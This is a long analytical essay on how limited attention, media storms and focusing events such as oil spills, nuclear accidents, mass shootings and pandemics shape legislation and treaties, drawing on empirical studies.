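Scarce attention alone can turn a gradually worsening problem into a sudden change in policy. Suppose a committee can deal with one problem a year and always chooses the one with the largest backlog, the gap between current policy and what the evidence supports. Dealing with a problem reduces its backlog to zero. The backlog grows by 20 points a year for problem A, 13 for B and 3 for C.

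| Year | Backlog of A | Backlog of B | Backlog of C | Committee deals with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 13 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 20 | 26 | 6 | B |
| 3 | 40 | 13 | 9 | A |
| 4 | 20 | 26 | 12 | B |
| 5 | 40 | 13 | 15 | A |
| 6 | 20 | 26 | 18 | B |
| 7 | 40 | 13 | 21 | A |
| 8 | 20 | 26 | 24 | B |
| 9 | 40 | 13 | 27 | A |
| 10 | 20 | 26 | 30 | C |

Policy on C does not change for nine years and then moves 30 points at once in the tenth, although nothing special happens to C that year. The change comes when C's backlog passes a threshold that depends on the other problems. If A and B worsened twice as fast, the delay would be 18 years. Slowly accumulating harms such as climate change are in C's position, and they go unaddressed longest when the rest of the agenda is busiest.

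Real committees do not have a list of backlogs to consult. They depend on signals, and news coverage is one that researchers can count.

### Media storms and congressional hearings

Budget studies observe what governments do and infer how they handled the information. Walgrave and colleagues measured both by comparing the share of hearings on each of 16 domestic topics with the topic's share of front-page stories in the *New York Times*, month by month from 1996 to 2006. They used 31,034 stories.

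A media storm is a sudden, large surge of news coverage of one topic. Walgrave and colleagues counted a surge as a storm if coverage rose by at least 150% in a week, took up at least a fifth of the front page and lasted at least a week. They identified 61 storms about events in the United States, including Hurricane Katrina and the Columbine school shooting.

When none of the previous three months had a media storm, each extra percentage point of front-page coverage an issue received in that time was associated with a 0.26-point larger share of congressional hearings. The difference was 0.39 points if one of those months had a storm and 0.53 points if two did. Walgrave and colleagues conclude that Congress reacts disproportionately once coverage passes a threshold.

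Their full estimate is less dramatic. If *M* is a topic's average percentage of the front page over three months and *S* is the number of those months with a storm, the predicted share of hearings changes by 0.26*M* − 2.40*S* + 0.13*MS*, leaving out the other variables. At a given level of coverage, a storm therefore adds to the prediction only if *M* is above about 18, and the average topic had 3% of the front page. The extra response seems to come from a few very large stories, although coverage and storms overlap so much that the separate estimates are uncertain. When the researchers analysed months with and without storms separately, the difference was only marginally significant. All their variables together explained about 5% of the variation over time within topics.

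The direction of influence between the press and Congress is also uncertain, because hearings generate news. Walgrave and colleagues found influence in both directions, but more from the press to Congress. They do not claim that coverage acts independently of events. Congress would presumably have investigated Katrina even if newspapers had covered it less.

### An experiment with newsrooms

An experiment can separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of the events it reports. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main trials. For each of 35 trials, two to five outlets agreed to write about a subject in one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to have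 similar news and randomly chose which week the articles would appear. The outlets could not use breaking news because the articles had to be timely in either week.

Posts on Twitter about the policy area rose by 19.4% on the first day. Over the week the articles produced 13,166 additional posts, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume or about 10% of a normal week's. The effect was similar among Democrats and Republicans and had faded to almost nothing by the sixth day. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 points towards the view in the articles.

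This is strong evidence that a few small outlets can change what people talk about, at least in the quiet weeks the researchers tended to choose. But the outcome was Twitter posts, so the experiment cannot show whether any legislator acted differently. Walgrave and Van Aelst cite older experimental work in which policymakers who had watched a television news report rated its subject as more important and government action on it as more urgent.

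### Tests on climate change

Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz (2011), in *Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969-2005*, used vector autoregression to study attention to global warming. This method predicts each data series from its own past and the past of the others. They tracked carbon dioxide concentration, an index of extreme weather in the United States, high-profile international events and developments in climate science. These factors generally raised attention, but their effects differed between the media and Congress.

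Carbon dioxide rose every year, which can help explain gradual growth in hearings, but the jump from three to 21 must be due to the events and the threshold. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of climate speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, also found that attention followed news stories and outside events.

### Attention without action

Walgrave and Van Aelst compared 19 studies of whether the media set the political agenda. Almost half found a strong effect, and seven found little or none. All the studies with strong effects measured what the review calls symbolic agendas, such as presidential speeches, while studies of laws and budgets found much less. Hearings are closer to symbolic agendas than to laws and budgets, so the results on media storms probably overstate the influence of coverage on binding rules. Wolfe and colleagues report that media attention affected how long a bill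 took to become law but had no direct effect on whether it passed.

*Problem expansion and solution containment*, a dissertation on the climate debate, finds that news coverage moves a complex problem up the agenda but limits how comprehensive the proposed solutions are.

After the burst of the late 1980s, Congress held about eight climate hearings a year until 2006. Vedlitz and colleagues classified 955 written testimonies and found that 75% favoured measures to limit climate change or adapt to it, though some of these mainly wanted more research. Only 7% opposed new policy, yet no binding federal limit on emissions followed until 2010.

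Lack of attention explains the slow start on climate change much better than it explains the years after 1988, when delay helped opponents of regulation. Public interest in a problem tends to fade once people see what solving it would cost. The economist Anthony Downs named this pattern the issue-attention cycle in 1972.

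## When disasters change policy

Institutions can take years to hold a hearing on a slowly worsening problem but may hold one within days of a disaster. What happens next depends largely on who was already working on the problem and what they wanted done.

### Focusing events

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws officials' attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined the term precisely enough to test the idea. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and people can reasonably regard it as harmful or as a sign of greater harm to come. The harm is concentrated in one place or among people with a shared interest, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

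It matters that the public and officials learn of a disaster at the same time, because officials and companies usually know about a problem first and can prepare their account of it. Engineers knew about O-ring damage for years before the public did, but officials and the public learned of the Challenger disaster on the same day. Birkland's definition of a focusing event excludes asbestos diseases because they kill people one at a time, decades after exposure, though they have killed far more people than any oil spill or reactor accident.

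Birkland looked for three effects. The first was a change in the agenda, which he traced through news coverage and testimony to Congress. The second was group mobilisation, meaning which groups testified after an event and whether they attacked existing policy. The third was attempts to widen or contain the issue. Groups that want change present the event as a symptom of bad policy and try to draw in new participants, while those that support existing policy call it a freak accident and try to leave it to the usual specialists. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the easiest way to contain the issue was to blame the captain, who had been drinking ashore. Environmental groups instead talked about single-hulled tankers and a failed clean-up plan.

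Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. After hurricanes, members of Congress and local officials came to hearings mostly to talk about relief money. Hardly any national groups argued for stronger buildings or for keeping houses off the shore, so the subject faded once the relief arrived. A small but organised group of seismologists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for research and safer construction. Congress set up a national earthquake programme in 1977, but the scientists had less success persuading people to pay for strengthening old buildings.

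Oil spills set environmental groups against a large industry, but nobody could deny the damage, and pictures of oiled birds helped the environmentalists. Nuclear power was even more polarised, and the harm from the Three Mile Island accident was invisible and disputed. Critics said the accident had nearly become a catastrophe, while the industry said the safety systems had worked. The accident led to a great deal of testimony but gave neither side a decisive advantage in Congress.

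On this evidence, organised advocates matter because they offer an explanation and a remedy, and remain active after media coverage fades. The comparison cannot prove this, since the four kinds of disaster differ in other ways. For example, an oil spill, unlike a hurricane, has a culprit with money.

### The Exxon Valdez and the fourteen-year bill

The Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons (42 million litres) of oil. Congress had been trying to pass a general law on oil spills since 1975. A few months after the accident, Jones (1989) recounted those attempts in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*. Jones, a North Carolina Democrat, chaired the House committee on shipping and had sponsored the bill from the start.

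The bill would have made spillers liable for damage and set up a fund, paid for by a charge on each barrel of oil, to compensate victims when the spiller's liability ran out. Jones's committee approved a version in every Congress. The House passed it in five, and the Senate passed its own version twice. The main obstacle was pre-emption, or whether the federal law should override the states' own liability laws and clean-up funds. House bills generally overrode at least some of them. The Senate's 1986 bill, from George Mitchell of Maine, left them all in place.

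Several large spills did not settle the argument. In December 1976 the Argo Merchant went aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, and lost about 8.5 million gallons of oil. The Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million off Brittany in 1978, and in 1979 the Ixtoc I well began a leak that released more than 125 million into the Gulf of Mexico. In 1980 another disaster hindered the oil bill. After the discovery of buried chemicals under the Love Canal neighbourhood in New York State, Congress was hurrying through a law on toxic waste, and the oil bill's sponsors attached their provisions to it. Negotiators dropped the oil provisions but kept the bill's nickname, Superfund.

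After the Exxon Valdez spill, both chambers of Congress passed versions of an oil spill bill by November 1989, according to *1990*, a history from Alyeska, the company that runs the Alaska oil pipeline. The House vote was 375 to 5. Reconciling the two versions took another nine months. The Texas Observer (1990) reported in June that shipping and oil companies had held up the bill, and that oil interests opposed double hulls and wanted federal law to override state law. At the time, another tanker, the Mega Borg, was burning and leaking oil off Galveston.

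The companies lost on both points. The Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 phased in double hulls and let states impose additional liability, according to the summary in Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 518*. But the act also capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, after President George H. W. Bush threatened to veto it without a cap, according to a Cato Institute analyst quoted by Mulkern (2010) in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*.

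Congress had debated most of the ideas in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 for years before the Exxon Valdez spill, but the spill made it embarrassing to block the bill. According to a legal analysis, *In the Wake of the Exxon Valdez*, the pre-emption of state law had been "an insurmountable obstacle" before the accident, and the House gave way on it afterwards. Bush's election and Mitchell's rise to Senate majority leader also helped, as they did with the acid rain law. Congress had already approved a tax to pay for the act's fund, but the tax would take effect only if the rest of the law passed by the end of 1990. A similar deadline had expired in 1987 without result, so the tax alone was not enough.

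In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Isacks, in *Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later*, puts the spill at 168 million gallons, about fifteen times the size of the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska. Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress, yet a Senate bill to lift the $75 million liability cap stalled. Mulkern reported that August that the Gulf spill had produced fewer striking pictures than the Alaska spill, that oil prices were higher, and that Republicans thought opposing the bill would win them votes. Some Democrats from oil-producing states also opposed it.

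Two years after the explosion, former members of the presidential commission on the spill gave the Obama administration a B for its response, the industry a C+ and Congress a D (*Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says*, Los Angeles Times, 2012). Congress later directed most of the fines to the Gulf states but left the cap in place. The changes to drilling safety came from the Interior Department, which could act under existing law.

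### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but officials contradicted each other and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. According to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, a commission appointed by President Carter and led by John Kemeny prompted reforms in operator training and emergency planning. The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and lets every member see how the others perform.

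Other governments sent observers and revised their own training but did not negotiate a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, kept its safety standards voluntary.

The agency did go back to an old idea, though. In 1967 it had sent governments model agreements on helping each other in a nuclear emergency, but the only such agreement it had ever concluded was with the Nordic countries in 1963, according to the IAEA (1986). In 1982 its board asked for a new group of experts. Their work led to two sets of non-binding guidelines, the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) and its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The second set covered what to tell neighbours when radioactive material might cross a border.

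On 26 April 1986, fifteen months after the second set of guidelines, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing in public until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. On 21 May the IAEA's board asked for two treaties that would take the guidelines into account. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed both texts by consensus on 15 August (IAEA, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection*, 1986). The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

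The treaties were narrow, and neither deals with how to build or run a reactor. One requires a country to notify others "forthwith" of an accident if radioactive material may cross a border and affect their safety. The other sets out how to request and offer help, and a country that receives a request may decline. The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, because most of the states that had them did not want to disclose military information. All five recognised nuclear powers did promise to report such accidents voluntarily. Some governments also complained that the wording would still allow a delay like the Soviet one. A treaty on reactor safety was not adopted until 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports.

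On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Experts gave the accident the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl. That September the IAEA's members adopted an action plan with no legal force. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety so that owners would have to upgrade existing plants, but in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration. Binding changes came from national governments and the EU. Japan created a new regulator in 2012, Germany passed a law to close its reactors, and the EU tightened its nuclear safety directive in 2014.

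### Five proposed conditions

The Option Space examined whether an AI accident might lead to a treaty. It looked at past warning shots, which are events short of catastrophe that make a larger future risk plain to decision-makers, and proposed five conditions under which they tend to produce international agreements. The table applies these conditions to four accidents. The Exxon Valdez spill is included to test whether the conditions also apply to a national law.

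| Condition | Exxon Valdez | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a rare natural one |
| Cross-border harm | No | No | Yes, across Europe | Slight |
| Political alignment | Yes | For reform at home | For notification and help | Not for binding standards |
| Ready solutions | A bill from 1975 | Reforms at home, no draft treaty | Guidelines from 1984 and 1985 | Proposals, but disputed ones |
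| Result | National law in 17 months | Reform at home, no treaty | Two treaties in five months | Non-binding plan in six months |

The IAEA existed at the time of all three nuclear accidents, so having an institution in place cannot explain why their results differed. It probably does explain the speed of the response in 1986. The Option Space argues that during the Cold War neither side would readily have joined a conference convened by the other, but that the Soviet Union was already an IAEA member. Governments can also act quickly when no suitable forum exists. In the 1990s, those that wanted a ban on landmines created their own forum and had a treaty in 14 months.

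The cause was also clear in every case. At Fukushima, though, it was a tsunami, so governments with inland reactors could treat the accident as Japan's problem. Birkland would call this containing the issue.

Cross-border harm convincingly explains why Chernobyl led to a quick treaty and Three Mile Island did not. After Chernobyl, dozens of governments had the same complaint, that nobody had told them about the accident. Most of Fukushima's fallout went into the Pacific, and Japan did not hide the accident for two days as the Soviet Union had, so there was no comparable gap in the law for a treaty to fill quickly.

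Ready solutions helped in 1986 and 1990, but the oil bill had been just as ready when the Amoco Cadiz sank. Political alignment is the only condition left that fits all the cases. It is also the least useful for prediction, because the best evidence that governments were aligned is usually that they agreed. To test this condition, somebody would have to record the alignment before the event. The Option Space calls its conditions "a rough map", and with four accidents and five conditions, nobody could be much more precise.

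Cost may also affect whether a disaster changes policy. Within months of Chernobyl, governments accepted a duty to notify other countries of nuclear accidents, which cost them little. After Fukushima, they rejected a binding requirement to upgrade their own reactors, which would have cost more. The emergency response team set up after the Morris worm was also cheap.

### Disasters that changed nothing

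Lists of disasters and the laws they caused are easy to compile, but they leave out disasters that led to no law, such as the Argo Merchant oil spill, which few people now remember. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article on the oil law, concludes that legislation usually follows a crisis. It pairs Love Canal with Superfund, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India with an American law on disclosing chemical hazards, and the Exxon Valdez with the 1990 act.

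Selective memory can greatly exaggerate how often disasters change policy. Suppose a country has 100 disasters and passes a law after ten of them. If writers remember all ten but only nine of the other 90, their list will have 19 disasters, and laws will seem to follow more than half of all disasters when they actually follow only 10%.

Oil spills show the same pattern on a small scale. Congress passed a major law in 1970, after the Torrey Canyon spill off Britain and the Santa Barbara blowout in California, and another after the Exxon Valdez spill. It passed no general law after the Argo Merchant, the Amoco Cadiz, Ixtoc I or Deepwater Horizon. Even the cases where a law followed may overstate the effect of disasters, because some of those laws would have passed eventually anyway.

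People can also underestimate a disaster's effect on policy by judging it too early or counting only treaties. Three Mile Island had produced no treaty by 1980, but it had led to an American institute that nuclear operators used as the model for a worldwide inspection body after Chernobyl.

### Every mass shooting for 25 years

Starting with the events and then looking for laws avoids the selection problem. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) did this for the United States in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020. They identified 169 mass shootings between 1989 and 2014. They counted a shooting only if it killed at least four people, at least three of them neither related to nor romantically involved with the killer, and did not arise from gangs, drugs or another crime. They also collected 20,409 gun bills introduced in the 50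 state legislatures, 3,199 of which became law.

Nobody can predict which state will have the next shooting, so the timing is close to random. The researchers compared each state's legislation in the year after a shooting with its own usual level and with what other states did in the same year. They also ran the analysis with invented shootings at random dates and found no effect.

A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills by about 15%, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional hour of gun-related television news after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills, though deadlier shootings also got more coverage. Mass shootings accounted for only about 0.13% of gun deaths, but each mass-shooting death had, by a rough estimate, as much effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun murders. This supports Birkland's view that sudden, visible harm affects policy more than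 the total amount of harm does.

In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions rose by 115% in the year after a shooting. In states with Democratic-controlled legislatures, there was no significant change in either direction. Across all states, the number of laws tightening restrictions did not increase significantly.

Some of these findings are less certain than the figure for bills. To decide whether each law tightened or loosened gun rules, the researchers hired pairs of people who didn't know the study's purpose to read summaries of the laws. The pairs agreed on only 52% of the laws, and the analysis of direction uses the 37% that both readers called clearly tightening or clearly loosening. The average state passed fewer than three gun laws of any kind a year, so a 115% increase is still a small number of laws. After shootings that killed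 ten or more people, tightening laws did increase under both parties, but that result rests on 11 cases.

The method also misses reactions outside the state where a shooting happened. New York tightened its gun laws a month after the 2012 murders at Sandy Hook school in Connecticut, but the estimate excludes that change. On average, the researchers found no significant spillovers into neighbouring states.

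Even so, Luca and colleagues provide the best evidence that a focusing event does not determine which policy follows. Each party already had a preferred remedy, and a mass shooting gave the party in power an occasion to enact it. Florida's Republican legislature both tightened and loosened its gun laws. In March 2018, weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, it raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21. The next year it allowed teachers to carry guns in class.

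*Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) found that a mass shooting cost Republicans 1.7 percentage points of the vote in the county where it happened, so legislators were not simply following local voters. Gun owners' stronger organisation probably explains more of the legislators' behaviour. For most of those 25 years, gun control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership, and gun owners were readier to write letters and give money.

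Poliquin expected this to change. He told the UCLA Anderson Review that supporters of stricter laws were becoming better organised and would have specific policies to promote whenever the issue made news. In June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed its first major gun-control law in nearly thirty years. One law does not prove him right, but it is what we would expect from Birkland's argument.

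### Countries and cities after natural disasters

Natural disasters allow the same approach on a larger scale. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, studied 85 countries that had reported to the United Nations on their progress in reducing disaster risk. Each country scored itself from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning. The researchers compared each country's change in scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with how frequent and severe its disasters had been in the earlier period, relative to its own past.

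Most countries reported some improvement, but those with more or worse disasters did not improve more. If anything, they improved slightly less. This held whether disasters were measured by deaths, people affected, economic losses or number of events.

The scores are a weak measure of policy change, however. Japan's did not change after the 2011 tsunami, although the government replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. Countries that started with high scores had little room to improve, and officials were scoring their own work. The study is stronger evidence that disasters do not reliably improve policy than that they never do. Chile, which also suffered exceptional losses in those years, reported the second-largest improvement.

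In *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022) matched 673 disasters with 3,604 steps that cities had reported taking to adapt to climate change, such as flood defences. The number of deaths had little or no effect on what cities did. Economic losses led to more measures against the same kind of disaster, but only in politically stable countries where officials gain their posts on merit.

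These governments therefore responded more to economic losses than to deaths, and only where they had the administrative capacity to do so. This may be partly because rich countries lose more property and fewer people in disasters. Only recent disasters had any effect. Cities in regions with more frequent disasters took fewer measures against types of disaster they had not recently experienced, which is a bad sign for preparation against risks that have not yet caused serious damage.

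## Why attention fades: pandemic preparedness

Nohrstedt and colleagues found that only recent disasters affected how cities prepared. Anthony Downs offered an explanation for such short memories in his 1972 essay "Up and Down with Ecology". *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces much of the essay.

Downs described five stages. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public hardly notices. Then a dramatic event brings "alarmed discovery", along with great confidence that society can soon solve the problem. Next, people gradually learn what a solution would require, including sacrifices by those who benefit from the way things are, such as drivers who cause smog but like their cars. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, others avoid thinking about the problem because it feels threatening, and the rest get bored, usually while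 a newer issue is attracting attention. In the post-problem stage, the issue regains public attention only occasionally, but agencies and programmes founded during the excitement nearly always survive, so the problem still gets more attention than it did before its discovery.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested part of this on American federal agencies and found that organisational activity peaked with public concern or just after it. If so, a government has to build its response to a problem quickly.

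Downs thought the cycle mostly affected problems that hurt a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited many other people, and were no longer exciting. Pandemics fit this description only loosely. Almost everyone suffers during one and nobody suffers between them, so interest fades partly because the disease goes away. That is a more reasonable cause than boredom, but it reduces funding in the same way.

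### Panic and neglect

Health officials call their own version of the cycle "panic and neglect". After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million to prepare for emergencies. By 2020 the annual grant was $675 million, roughly half as much after inflation. Congress adds money once an emergency begins. It approved $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014, two months after the first case was diagnosed in the United States. When the Zika virus arrived in 2016, Congress took more than seven months to agree on new funds, and in the meantime the Obama administration moved over $500 million from the Ebola money to the Zika response.

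Short election cycles make it tempting for politicians to neglect pandemic preparedness. If a serious pandemic has a 3% chance of starting in any given year, a president who pays for preparations has an 11% chance of seeing one begin within a four-year term. At that rate, there is an even chance that the next one is more than 22 years away. Medical masks last about five years in storage, so a government that always kept a supply ready would probably throw away several stockpiles before it used one.

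### Votes for relief, none for prevention

The best-known evidence that voters encourage this comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). They studied nearly all 3,141 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each election, they recorded the damage from natural disasters in the previous three years, federal spending on relief and on preparedness, and the vote for the president's party. They then compared each county's figures with its usual level and with the national pattern that year.

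Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, which works out at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on the vote, even when projects began and finished within a single presidential term. The delay before the benefits arrive therefore cannot be the whole reason. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on things like clearing debris. They may prefer a cheque to a public good, and almost everything a government does to prepare for a pandemic is a public good.

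Politicians appear to have understood that voters reward spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so the extra 1% cost $6.7 million. Each extra dollar therefore avoided about $7.37 of damage in the next election cycle alone.

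Flood defences also keep working after the next election. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the defences lose 6% of their value a year and that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Over four years these compound to about 26% and 17%, so the benefit in each later cycle is the previous one divided by 1.26 × 1.17, or about 1.47. Adding up the benefits over all future cycles gives roughly $15 per dollar spent.

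People arguing for prevention now often cite that number, frequently without its margin of error. The standard error on the 0.105 figure is 0.042, so a 95% confidence interval for the one-cycle saving runs from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar, and even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that governments may already have paid for the most urgent projects, in which case the next dollar would achieve less. It covers floods and storms, which recur often enough to measure, and nobody can make an equivalent calculation for pandemics.

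Legislators may underestimate how much voters care about preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which draws on a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, but voters are more interested in paying for preparedness than legislators assume. That interest may not carry over into elections, because people can favour flood defences when an interviewer asks and forget them on polling day. Politicians could still try harder to remind them.

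### SARS and the new health regulations

SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. Chinese officials concealed its extent for months. The virus infected about 8,100 people in nearly thirty countries and killed 774 before health workers contained it in July 2003.

The International Health Regulations, a treaty among the members of the World Health Organization (WHO), were then badly out of date, requiring governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Members had asked for a revision in 1995 but, as with the American oil spill bill, made little progress until a disaster. After SARS they finished it in under two years, adopting the new regulations in May 2005. Governments now had to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing any event that might be an international emergency, whatever the disease.

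The regulations also required every country to build the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks by 2012. They provided no money for this and set no penalty for failing. Many governments asked for more time, and by late 2014 only 64 of 196 countries had told WHO that they had the required capacities.

### The American plan of 2005

The United States made its most serious pandemic preparations when there was no pandemic. In 2005, a strain of bird flu, H5N1, was spreading in Asia and had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Hurricane Katrina had just caught the government unprepared, and President George W. Bush had read a history of the 1918 flu that summer. In November he published a national strategy and asked for $7.1 billion. Congress provided about $6 billion, much of it for vaccine factories and antiviral drugs.

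The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act followed in December 2006. It put one senior health official in charge of emergency preparedness and created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have no ordinary market.

The 2009 flu pandemic came from a different strain and was milder than planners had feared. Some European politicians accused WHO of exaggerating it. The United States distributed about 85 million N95 respirators, masks that filter fine particles, from its national stockpile and did not replace most of them. In early 2020 the stockpile held roughly 12 million.

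### Ebola, and the warnings of 2019

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa began in December 2013. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned in June 2014 that the epidemic was out of control, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until August. More than 11,000 people died. Reviews criticised WHO's slowness, and in 2016 it set up a single programme for health emergencies. Governments and charities founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017 to pay for vaccines against diseases that had not yet caused large epidemics.

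Attention had moved on again by 2018, when the White House merged its global health security team into a larger office. Three warnings came in 2019. From January to August, the US health department ran an exercise with 12 states called Crimson Contagion, in which a new flu from China killed 586,000 Americans. Its draft report in October described unclear lines of authority, too little money, and states that could not get the supplies they needed. In September the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group set up by WHO and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and complained of "a cycle of panic and neglect". In October the first Global Health Security Index, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University, rated the readiness of 195 countries and found an average score of 40 out of 100.

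Most of the weaknesses were old, and officials knew about them before these reports came out. It would be unfair to blame governments for failing to act on the reports themselves, since the new coronavirus was spreading by December and nobody can rebuild a stockpile in two months.

### Did the preparedness scores predict anything?

The United States ranked first in the Global Health Security Index, with a score of 83.5, and Britain ranked second, but both then had some of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores on the index and on the Joint External Evaluation, a WHO-backed assessment by visiting experts, with their COVID-19 deaths per million up to July 2020. The correlations were weak, at 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluation. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly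 developed countries fared worse* notes that most published studies of the index concluded that it had failed its first real test. Several found that countries rated as better prepared had more deaths.

In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that the relationship between index scores and death rates in the larger EU countries and Britain changed sharply over the course of the pandemic. Early on, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship. By July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates (−0.55), and the correlation was stronger for deaths as a share of known cases (−0.74).

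The early pattern probably had little to do with preparedness. Rich countries have more air travel, so the virus reached them sooner, and they also have older populations and better death records. By 2021 vaccines had arrived, and well-organised health systems could deliver them. A correlation of −0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation in death rates unexplained, and Goldschmidt's sample is small.

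The index measured what a country had, not whether its leaders would use it. It did contain some warning signs, such as the United States ranking 175th on access to healthcare. Experience with earlier outbreaks may have been a better guide than scores. After SARS, Taiwan set up a national command centre for epidemics in 2004, and activated it in January 2020, before confirming its first case. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, South Korea changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency without full approval. It had a COVID-19 test in use by early February 2020. These are two selected examples, though, and being an island also helped Taiwan.

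### Five dates for pandemics

| Date | WHO members | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | October 1992, US Institute of Medicine report on emerging infections | The same |
| Official acknowledgement | May 1995, World Health Assembly resolutions | 1994, federal strategy on emerging infections |
| Serious agenda attention | May 2003, talks on new regulations during SARS | November 2005, national strategy |
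| First binding rule | May 2005, revised regulations | December 2006, preparedness act |
| Rule in effect | June 2007; June 2012 for national capacities, though most countries missed it | December 2006 |

The 1992 report is a better starting point for modern policy than earlier dates because it argued that new infections would keep emerging while governments were running down their defences. The choice is debatable, since doctors had known since 1918 how deadly flu could be, and governments had prepared for it before, as in the swine flu campaign of 1976.

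Counted this way, the first binding rules took 13 and 14 years, less than half as long as those on asbestos dust or carbon emissions. No industry fought them, and they demanded little, since no government faced a penalty for ignoring the international ones. The five dates also cover only the period until a rule takes effect, and the problems with pandemic policy mostly began after that.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

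COVID-19 shared several of the conditions that helped produce the Chernobyl treaties within five months, including harm across borders and an existing international body, but the WHO Pandemic Agreement took much longer. National leaders called for a treaty in March 2021, formal talks began the next year, and negotiators missed their May 2024 deadline. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's members vote, adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. Members had meanwhile amended the health regulations to add a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency. Those amendments took effect in September 2025, though not for the United States, which rejected them.

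The agreement commits governments, mostly in cautious language, to strengthen surveillance and health systems and to share knowledge. Under its main bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs, and participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations.

Poorer countries have reason to insist on access to vaccines in return for sharing samples. Around the end of 2006 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO's members settled the dispute with an arrangement that covers only flu. In 2021 rich countries bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant that November, other governments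 banned flights from the region. A health minister could reasonably conclude that sharing samples or findings quickly would hurt their country.

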